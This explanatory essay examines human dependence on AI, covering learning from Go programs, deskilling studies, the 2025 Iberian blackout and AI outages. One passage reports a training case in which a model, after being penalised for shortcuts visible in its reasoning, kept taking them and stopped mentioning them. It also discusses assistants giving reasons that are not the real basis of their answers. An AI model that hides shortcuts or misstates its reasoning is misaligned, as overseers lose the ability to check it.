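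There is much more evidence from Go, because many professionals have studied with AI. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how likely a player was to win after each move, and compared this with the program's own best move:

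quality = 100% − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance after the player's move)

The quality of a Go player's move can be measured as 100% minus the chance of winning it gives up compared with a program's move. If the program's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the quality is 97%. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion, Lee Sedol, in 2016 and similar programs became available. Players also began to depart from familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game.

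Go players seem to have learned something general about the game, not just memorized what the programs did. Memorizing probably played some part, since *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have agreed with a program's much more often since 2017. But Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that no one could have memorized.

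A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. However, *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes another study in which Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players serving in the Korean army, who couldn't use them, did not. The paper's own study of chess found that by 2021 programs like AlphaZero had not measurably improved the decisions of the world's top 20 players, perhaps because those players had already been training with very strong programs for years.

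People can learn from a machine and still be far from matching it. Go players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has been rated above 3,900, and a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. By the usual formula, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. So people can understand some of what these programs do but can't reproduce their play, and they need another program to tell them how good a move was. This dependence doesn't seem to have hurt Go players. They still choose their own moves in tournaments, so they have a reason to learn. Someone who lets an AI assistant do her work may not have that reason.

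### Judgements with no proof to check

We can test a Go player's skill by whether the player wins, and we can check whether a proof is valid. A parent who asks an assistant which of two schools would suit her daughter has no comparable test of the answer. She can check some facts, such as class sizes, but she has only the assistant's reasons to go on when assessing the judgement itself.

The reasons an AI assistant gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it. Tao calls current AI tools quite opaque about how they solve problems, especially when companies keep the workings of their models secret. This makes a proof harder to learn from but no less correct, because its validity doesn't depend on how someone arrived at it. With advice, how the assistant arrived at it can matter. Suppose an assistant recommends the first school a parent mentions, citing its small classes, but would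 have recommended whichever school she mentioned first. Even if everything it wrote about class sizes is true, she would be wrong to rely on the recommendation.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but people can't always rely on it to check a model, because training can change what the model writes without changing what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes accidentally penalising a model during training for shortcuts that showed up in its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google could discover this only because it had another way of telling when the model took a shortcut, which a parent asking a model about schools does not have.

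People give false reasons too, sometimes without knowing it. A manager who says he rejected an applicant for lack of experience may really have disliked the applicant's accent. In one way a model is easier to test than the manager. The parent can ask again in a new conversation with the schools in the opposite order, and a researcher can do this thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. If the answer changes with the order, class size wasn't the whole reason. But such tests reveal only the influences somebody thinks to look for.

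Like a deliberate slant, a hidden influence in a popular assistant could affect far more people than one manager's prejudice. Researchers would have a better chance of finding it because they could compare many cases, but each user would see only her own.

The case for a difference in kind is therefore stronger for everyday judgement than for mathematics, although AI's achievements in mathematics are more impressive. Mathematicians can check a proof that none of them could have found, and with enough effort they can learn from it. People can at best judge an assistant's advice by its track record, and for many personal questions nobody can compile one. The parent, for example, will see how her daughter does at the chosen school but can't find out how she would have done at the other one.

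## Whether using AI weakens skills more than earlier tools did

A parent who can't check an assistant's advice about schools has only her own judgement to rely on, so it matters whether years of asking assistants would weaken it. Nobody has measured that, but researchers have tested how well people do fractions, write code or find polyps after using AI. Earlier research asked similar questions about calculators, GPS and autopilots.

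### Calculators, GPS and autopilots

Calculators did less harm than many teachers feared. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at mathematics on paper. The exception was fourth grade, where steady calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back. Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found no harm to mathematical skills, even when students took their tests without calculators. However, the students in these studies used calculators in courses that also taught the mathematics, so the results are weak evidence about adults who last did long division at school.

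The evidence on GPS is more worrying, but there is much less of it. In *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and the heavier GPS users had declined more. People with a poor sense of direction may use GPS more, which could explain the link. The drivers' self-reports showed no sign of this, but 13 people are too few to settle the question.

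Pilots seem to retain manual flying skills longer than mental ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. How well they kept these mental skills seemed to depend on how closely they followed the flight while the automation was on.

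An automated system without AI led to a similar loss of skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used the system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

AI isn't the first tool to threaten mental skills, and the evidence on earlier tools is mixed. That evidence is also a weak baseline for judging AI, because few of the studies had a comparable group of people who had never used the tool.

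### Fractions and reading after a few minutes with AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. In each, one group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and a control group practised without AI. Then the assistant was removed and everyone did three more problems alone. The assistant was given each practice problem automatically, so in the fraction experiments a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants could also skip problems. Because there was no penalty for wrong answers, Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

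| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, controls | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment probably overstates the effect of using AI. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The experiment therefore partly compared the better problem solvers in the control group with nearly everyone in the AI group.

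In the second experiment, participants did three easy problems before practice began, and their scores decided who stayed in. The two groups lost similar shares of their participants, about 12% and 13%. The control group also had a sidebar showing worked solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the AI group lost the assistant. With these changes, the gap between the groups shrank to 6 points. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could well be. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group got 78% of test problems right and the control group got 85%.

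The third experiment used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American university entrance test. The gap was 13 points, and the difference in skipping was also larger than chance would easily produce. Dropping the AI group's two lowest scorers to make the groups equal in size narrowed the gap only to 11 points.

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so these results mix ability with willingness to try. Extra skipping could account for about half of the gap in each experiment (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13). Participants who skipped a problem because they had just lost help may have been able to solve it. They also earned nothing for correct answers, and might try harder in an exam.

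The AI group had not necessarily lost any ability, either. The controls in the second experiment had just worked through eleven fraction problems by hand, and many of the AI users hadn't, so the controls may simply have been better warmed up. Liu and colleagues tested people straight after a session of 10 to 15 minutes and point out that nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

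In the second experiment, test scores differed a lot depending on how people had used the assistant, but some of the difference seems to reflect ability or motivation they already had. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. The 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, far more than the controls. Since the controls had also practised without AI, the non-users must have been better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, although this hadn't shown in their results on the three easy problems. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of the people who asked for hints.

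The fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication. The 3-point loss it found could be due to chance, but the experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a 6-point loss. Its assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request, and fewer than 40% of the people with the plain assistant ever requested one. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask may explain why they found less harm.

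### Skills that people never learn

AI might do more damage to people who are learning something for the first time, because they have no skill yet to fall back on. Most adults do have one for fractions, for example, because they learned them long ago.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects learning in a high school in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). About 1,000 students practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4, with a version designed as a tutor, or with no AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues report in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) that students with unrestricted access did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on an exam without AI. These are relative changes, so a student who would have scored 60 out of 100 on the exam would get about 50. Maier and colleagues report that the students did not notice they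 had learned less.

Programmers had a similar experience. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to do a task with a code library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with an especially wide gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, so they learned less without saving much time. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI assistants, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. But 52 people is a small sample, and a quiz on the same day doesn't measure how well each group would know the library after using it for a month.

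*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in a traditional way. The chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. Because the test came so long after the studying, the result suggests that the harm to learning doesn't come only from annoyance at having just lost a helper.

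Other experiments found no loss. In a trial with 117 people, ChatGPT improved their essays but had no detectable effect on how much they learned. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students in a mathematical proof course were randomly assigned to get access to AI support earlier or later. Those who had it earlier got better homework marks, but the two groups did about equally well on a midterm without AI. Maier and colleagues also cite a review of coding studies in which generative AI made people more productive and had no significant effect on learning.

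These results are more consistent than they seem. In nearly all the studies, AI improved the work people did with it, and in none did plain, unrestricted access make them clearly better at working without it. The studies differ on whether it made people worse at working without it. A student who finishes her homework in half the time and learns just as much has saved time, but she may do worse in the exam than she expects if she thinks her homework mark measures what she can do alone.

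### Skills that people had and lost

It is harder to show that an experienced person has lost a skill, because the loss may take months and her work changes in other ways during that time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

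Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. If the drop is real, they missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 6 of every 100 of those patients.

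In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls this finding a signal that needs testing, not a demonstration. The finding is based on 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures without AI. The study compared procedures before and after AI was introduced, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors might become less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI is off. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may still be able to recognise an adenoma but look for it less carefully.

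A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced ones, it went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rate after the AI period was almost exactly the same as before it.

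The two studies can be compared, roughly, using odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio is the later odds divided by the earlier ones. For the Polish doctors:

(0.224 / 0.776) / (0.284 / 0.716) ≈ 0.73

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. They may have become slightly worse or slightly better, but a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

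This is reassuring about experienced doctors, though there were only six of them. AI didn't help them find more polyps even while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. By the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average, and doctors normally improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, their lack of improvement is a loss. Some of them also did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14.

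*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as the term for lost skill in the formula for the loss on withdrawal. Neither colonoscopy study could measure this because neither had a group of doctors who worked without AI throughout.

### From minutes to years

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study that made headlines, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays with a language model, with a search engine or with neither. Each person wrote for only about an hour in total, in three 20-minute sessions over four months, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). The people who used the language model were worse at quoting from their own essays straight afterwards, and electrodes on their scalps picked up less coordinated activity between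 brain regions while they wrote.

People's brains probably work less hard when an AI model writes the essay, but measuring brain activity during that task can't show whether their abilities have declined. People also tend to remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they accepted from a model. Finding out whether using the model had weakened any skill required participants to work without it, and only 18 volunteers returned for a session in which they switched between writing with and without the model. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that lasting decline is still a hypothesis.

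*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a several-week study by Rani and colleagues. Participants did better with AI's help, but their accuracy on new items just after using it declined from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so boredom could have caused the decline.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a much longer period, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. Graph problems were much harder to give to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students were using AI, they should have sped up on word problems only.

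By eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students were spending 27% less time on word problems, relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders, who usually have less freedom to use a chatbot. Students didn't speed up on word problems at all in supervised placement tests.

The supervised tests also included a few questions assigned at random, and on these the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 70% to about 64%. The estimate comes from 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

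Rismanchian and colleagues say they can think of no other cause that would lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones. But the rise and the fall may have had separate causes. Students pasting questions into a chatbot would explain the rise, while something else, such as weaker reading, could explain the fall. The two kinds of question had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, which counts against a gradual decline in reading, although the records for these questions go back only to 2020. The researchers also didn't observe who used AI, and they timed the practice of one group of students but analysed the tests of another. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

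I still give this study a lot of weight, because it covers nearly three years of ordinary homework and agrees with the experiments by Bastani and Barcaui. Like those experiments, it is mainly about what students failed to learn. Nobody has yet spent years tracking skilled adults who use AI and comparing them with similar adults who don't.

Even if particular skills fade, general mental abilities may not. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory (holding a few things in mind at once). Decades of research on brain training have found that practice improves the task people practise and little else. Cash and colleagues argue that if basic abilities are that hard to raise, they may also be hard to lower. They leave open how AI might affect these abilities over decades or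 in early childhood, because schooling does seem to raise them modestly.

Green fears that people will lose the general ability to solve problems. On the present evidence, someone who has AI do her statistics will probably get worse at statistics, but there is no good evidence that she will get worse at planning a holiday, unless AI does that for her too.

### AI compared directly with older tools

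Several of these experiments compared AI with web search, which makes them the best evidence on whether AI weakens skills more than earlier tools did. None of the experiments compared AI with a calculator, GPS or an autopilot.

Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025), in which people learned about a topic through either Google or an AI and then, without either, wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and learned less. They wrote shorter, more similar advice, which readers found less helpful. People using Google had to open several pages and combine the information themselves, whereas the AI did that for its users. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, both groups could search the web, so the 17-point difference was the loss from using an assistant, beyond any loss from searching. Kosmyna's participants also remembered less of their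 essays after using a language model than after using a search engine.

*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) found less of a difference in a small study of essays. People's essays improved with either tool, and the only significant difference afterwards was in accuracy, which was higher with the language model. However, a person can write an accurate essay without remembering much of it.

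AI probably leaves people knowing less than web search does, at least when they let it do the summarising. Whether it weakens skills more than calculators did is an open question. Rismanchian and colleagues write that calculators and spreadsheets caused no decline like the one on ALEKS, but they didn't test this. The old calculator reviews only partly support their claim, because the students in them used calculators within a course. Those students are fairly compared with students who use AI under similar guidance. In Bastani's study, students with the tutor version did no worse on the exam than those without AI.

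Likewise, an adult alone with an assistant is more like a driver alone with GPS or the accountants with their software, and those older tools seem to have weakened people's skills too. A calculator with a fraction key could have solved most of Liu's fraction problems, but the control group in the second experiment was told not to use one. If a third group had practised with such a calculator, it might have done just as badly on the test. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the "AI" was only a button that showed the correct place of one object in a logic puzzle. The people who faced the smallest penalty for pressing it were later just as accurate as people who had never had it, but they took about 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. A printed answer key might have had the same effect.

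This suggests that the harm comes from getting answers, whichever machine supplies them. AI supplies answers for many more tasks than calculators did, so it may still weaken people's skills more overall, even if it does no more harm than a calculator on any task both can do.

### Designs that protect skill

If the problem is that assistants give answers, they could give hints instead. Bastani's tutor version asked students questions and filled gaps in their knowledge without giving them solutions, which removed most of the harm. *Beyond Access* (2026) studied a university statistics course. On one quiz taken without help, students with a guided language model averaged 23 points more than students with no model and 16 more than students with an unrestricted one. On the final exam, both differences were about 14 points. The study was exploratory, and every difference except the 23-point one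 could be due to chance. Still, it is one of the few signs that AI can leave students better off than no AI.

Giving students hints instead of answers also has problems. Long before chatbots, some students using computer tutors clicked through the hints until the answer appeared, and they tended to learn less. Maier and colleagues add that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and that other students get around the restriction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a learning mode that guides students with questions, but a tired student can switch to the ordinary assistant.

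Another approach is to charge for help. In the logic-puzzle experiment, each press of the button reduced a participant's bonus by either 1.5 or 2.7 cents. People who paid the higher price asked for help about half as often, although the difference could be due to chance, and later solved puzzles as quickly as those who had never had the button. Maier and colleagues used points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points without help or with guidance only, 5 after asking for an intermediate step, and 1 after asking for the full answer. People used the assistant less but did no better on the test. Some may have avoided useful guidance as well as answers, even though guidance didn't reduce their points.

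Feedback worked better. After each practice problem, a language model read a participant's conversation with the assistant and wrote three short notes on how she had used it, what that meant for her practice and what to watch for in the next problems. The notes didn't tell her how much help to ask for. People who got them were about as likely as others to ask for an answer at some point, but after asking for one, they asked for the next one too 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without the notes.

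They also did better on the test. With the notes alone, people got 67% right, compared with 62% for the plain assistant and 65% for no AI. Maier and colleagues had predicted an improvement and tested only for that. Under a stricter test that allows for a change in either direction, the result falls just short of significance. The result also doesn't show that AI with feedback is better than no AI. The notes' main advantage is that someone who only wants to get a task done can still get the full answer.

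Other studies suggest more ways to use AI without losing skill. Three of the six patterns that Shen and Tamkin saw among their programmers preserved learning, and in all three the programmers kept thinking about the code. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also reports that people who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better without it afterwards. People chose their own way of working in both studies, so the people who chose these methods may already have been better learners. Cash and colleagues mention early evidence that treating AI's output as an example to imitate can improve later work done without AI.

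For people who already have a skill, the obvious remedy is to work by hand regularly, as pilots do. Cash and colleagues say it is an open question whether this would preserve skills where people use AI daily, and how often they would need to do it. It may not be enough, because the Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI and their results on those procedures still got worse. If this happened because they had stopped looking as carefully, doing more procedures without AI might not help unless something also made them look, such as finding out afterwards what they had missed.

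## What happens when electricity or AI fails

Pilots practise flying by hand because an autopilot can fail in mid-flight. Much of the harm from losing a skill comes when the tool that replaced it stops working, so the harm from relying on AI depends partly on how often it fails, for how long, and what people can do in the meantime. Electricity is a useful comparison because engineers have had more than a century to learn how to restore power after an outage.

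### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, considers it the continent's most significant power failure in over two decades, according to *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

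The main problem was high voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets high enough to damage them. But some generators also help hold the voltage down, so when one of these disconnects, the voltage can rise further and cause others to disconnect. The 49 experts who investigated for ENTSO-E (2026) blamed a combination of factors, including swings in the grid's voltage and power, gaps in voltage control and the loss of generators in Spain. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the experts considered the grid's inability to control high voltage a key factor.

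During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, trains stopped between stations, and card payments and mobile networks failed. Press reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, some of them from candle fires and generator fumes. Spain's main employers' association, CEOE, estimated the cost at €1.6 billion, about 0.1% of the country's annual output. Portugal restored its transmission network at 00:22 that night and Spain at 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest.

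### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because they have pumps, fans and control systems that normally run on power from the grid. Engineers call restarting a grid without outside power a black start. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Operators find out what still works and open switches to split the dead network into sections. Otherwise the first generator to start would face the demand of a whole region.
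2. They start a station that needs no outside power, often a hydroelectric one. Batteries or a diesel generator run its controls and open the gates, and falling water does the rest.
3. They send power from this station down a line to a larger one, which can then run its own pumps and fans.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand equal. This creates an "island", a small grid that runs by itself.
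5. They join islands together once the voltage, frequency and timing of their currents match.

Reconnecting customers is delicate because a small island has so little momentum. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and most of their large generators spin in step with it. If demand exceeds supply by ΔP, the missing energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down. Until their controls respond, the frequency f falls at the rate

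f × ΔP / 2E

where E is the energy stored in the machines' rotation. Suppose an island stores 2,000 megajoules, and operators connect a district that draws 50 megawatts more than they expected. The frequency starts to fall by 0.625 Hz a second. At that rate it would take 1.6 seconds to reach 49 Hz, where European grids start cutting off customers automatically. In a national grid with fifty times as much stored energy, the same mistake would lower the frequency by only about a hundredth of a hertz a second. Operators also have trouble predicting what a district will draw, since all its fridges and heaters switch on at once.

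By 15:30 Spain had eight separate sections of its grid, called islands, running, although Power Peak Digest reports that some early attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, credits hydroelectric plants and the power links to France and Morocco with helping to restore power in both countries.

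A black start also depends on preparation. Control rooms need batteries and their own phone lines, because mobile networks fail in a long blackout. Different companies own the power stations and the power lines, so they have to agree beforehand on who does what. Most operators will never restart a national grid after a real blackout, so they can only learn how by rehearsing.

### What AI outages have done so far

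AI services fail much more often than the grid does in most rich countries. In the 90 days to early September 2026, ChatGPT was unavailable for about 8 hours and Claude's website for about 13, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which uses the companies' own availability figures (99.64% and 99.4%). A typical household in western Europe loses electricity for less time than that in a whole year. The number of days with exceptionally many complaints about AI and cloud services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

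AI outages have done little visible harm. *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) reports that an OECD monitor recorded no injuries or other significant harm from a Claude outage in July 2026. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* describes a ChatGPT outage that lasted 34 hours, about twice as long as Spain's blackout. It warns that workers desperate to get back in might fall for a fake message offering access. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a startup founder's claim that productivity in Silicon Valley dropped by 90% after a Claude outage in February 2026, but nobody had measured it.

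Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that people traded significantly fewer shares during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Outages come at times largely unrelated to the markets, so they work rather like an experiment. Some investors evidently relied on ChatGPT to interpret the news.

A longer interruption came in the spring of 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which doesn't show such a fall. It covers more than 36,000 users of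 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and estimates the effect like this:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in Austria, France and Spain

Kreitmeir and Raschky used the change in three other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ChatGPT ban. Experienced programmers in Italy produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong.

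Investors seem to have expected worse. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms.

The ban was a mild test, though. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and many Italians probably got around the block. The GitHub study also covers only the first four working days, and *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that it can't show longer-term effects. Above all, the effect of losing a chatbot that got half its programming answers wrong is weak evidence of how losing one of today's would affect people.

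### Unwilling or unable to work without AI

By early 2026 some programmers were so reluctant to work without AI that they spoiled an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer over their tasks. That August it began a second study, with 57 programmers. They submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

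METR (2026) reports that more programmers than before declined to join its study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks from the study for the same reason. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

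Holding back the tasks that AI speeds up most makes it look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has five tasks that AI shortens from ten hours to two, and five that it doesn't shorten at all. If she withholds the first five from the experiment, the researchers will measure no time savings. In METR's raw results, AI shortened tasks by 18% for people from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, and either figure could be due to chance. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger and is redesigning the study. It is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay and having the researchers choose the tasks.

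These programmers, who typically had ten years of experience, were unwilling to work without AI but may still have been able to. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In terms of the formula for the loss on withdrawal, their unwillingness is good evidence that they would forgo a large benefit, but not that they had lost any skill.

Others may be unable to do some of their work without AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students in their twenties, who were asked to go four working days without language models. They put tasks off, gave up on some and accepted worse writing. One student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

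But several of them compared the experience to doing without a car, a dishwasher or Google, which is much less serious than a blackout. Some found that other people helped them more than the AI had, and some felt the work was more their own. They also knew they would have AI back within days. Waiting is a good way to cope with a short outage, and it probably explains much of why AI outages do so little harm, but a patient on a ventilator can't wait for electricity.

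### Failing together

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that all three going down at once is unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. ChatGPT's first fault lasted 34 minutes, and Claude had problems throughout.

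Independent failures would rarely overlap for so long. If ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.6%, and neither affects the other, then in 90 days (129,600 minutes) both should be down together for about

0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 ≈ 2.8 minutes

The overlap that morning was about twelve times as long. This comparison is rough, since a service that returns many errors still works for some people, and a single morning could be a coincidence. But the companies share some equipment. SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the partners who use it. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). OpenAI attributed its first fault to a routing error, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

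Paying for two assistants therefore protects customers less than it seems to. Notebookcheck points out that customers can rarely tell which services rely on the same infrastructure. They also have few large services to choose from. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together have nearly 80% of the market.

People who rely on the same AI model can also make the same mistakes while it is working, whereas a power cut leaves them to make their own decisions. Xiaoxue He (2026) used 21 ChatGPT outages to study small investors in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* and concluded that the chatbot leads them to trade alike, which adds to the risk for the whole market.

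### Whether AI could become the worse dependence

At present, a day without electricity is far worse than a day without AI. But *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure* (Kaminov, 2026) argues that losing AI could become more dangerous than losing electricity, because people may come to need AI to run and repair everything else. A hospital might still have its equipment but too few staff with practice making complex decisions without AI. A company might own software that none of its engineers understands, because AI agents wrote and maintained it. Organisations would have given up their human alternatives years earlier because keeping them looked inefficient.

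Lost skill makes an AI outage worse, but it doesn't by itself make the outage longer. The translator from the earlier example would do worse during an outage than if she had kept her skill, but she would be back to normal as soon as the AI was working again. The time needed to relearn a skill, which might be years, matters if the outage lasts for years or if people need that skill to restore the AI.

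The most serious part of Kaminov's argument concerns repairs. If engineers at an AI company relied on the company's own model to find faults in its servers, an outage would leave them without the tool they needed to end it. AI also fails when the systems beneath it fail. A fault at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, interrupted ChatGPT in November 2025, according to Oh and colleagues. If grid operators came to need AI to restart the grid, they couldn't do so while the AI itself had no electricity.

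Power stations generally need power to start, a circular problem that engineers solved by making sure some stations could start alone. Grid operators could avoid a similar problem with AI by keeping a way to restart the grid without it, but they would have to do so before the people who know how retire.

AI is also easier to back up than electricity. A trained model is a set of files, so its owner can copy it, store it in several countries and run it wherever there are suitable chips. Power stations can't be copied like this, and electricity is hard to store in bulk. Meeting Spain's lost demand from storage for 16 hours would have taken about 410 gigawatt-hours, as much as nearly seven million electric-car batteries hold.

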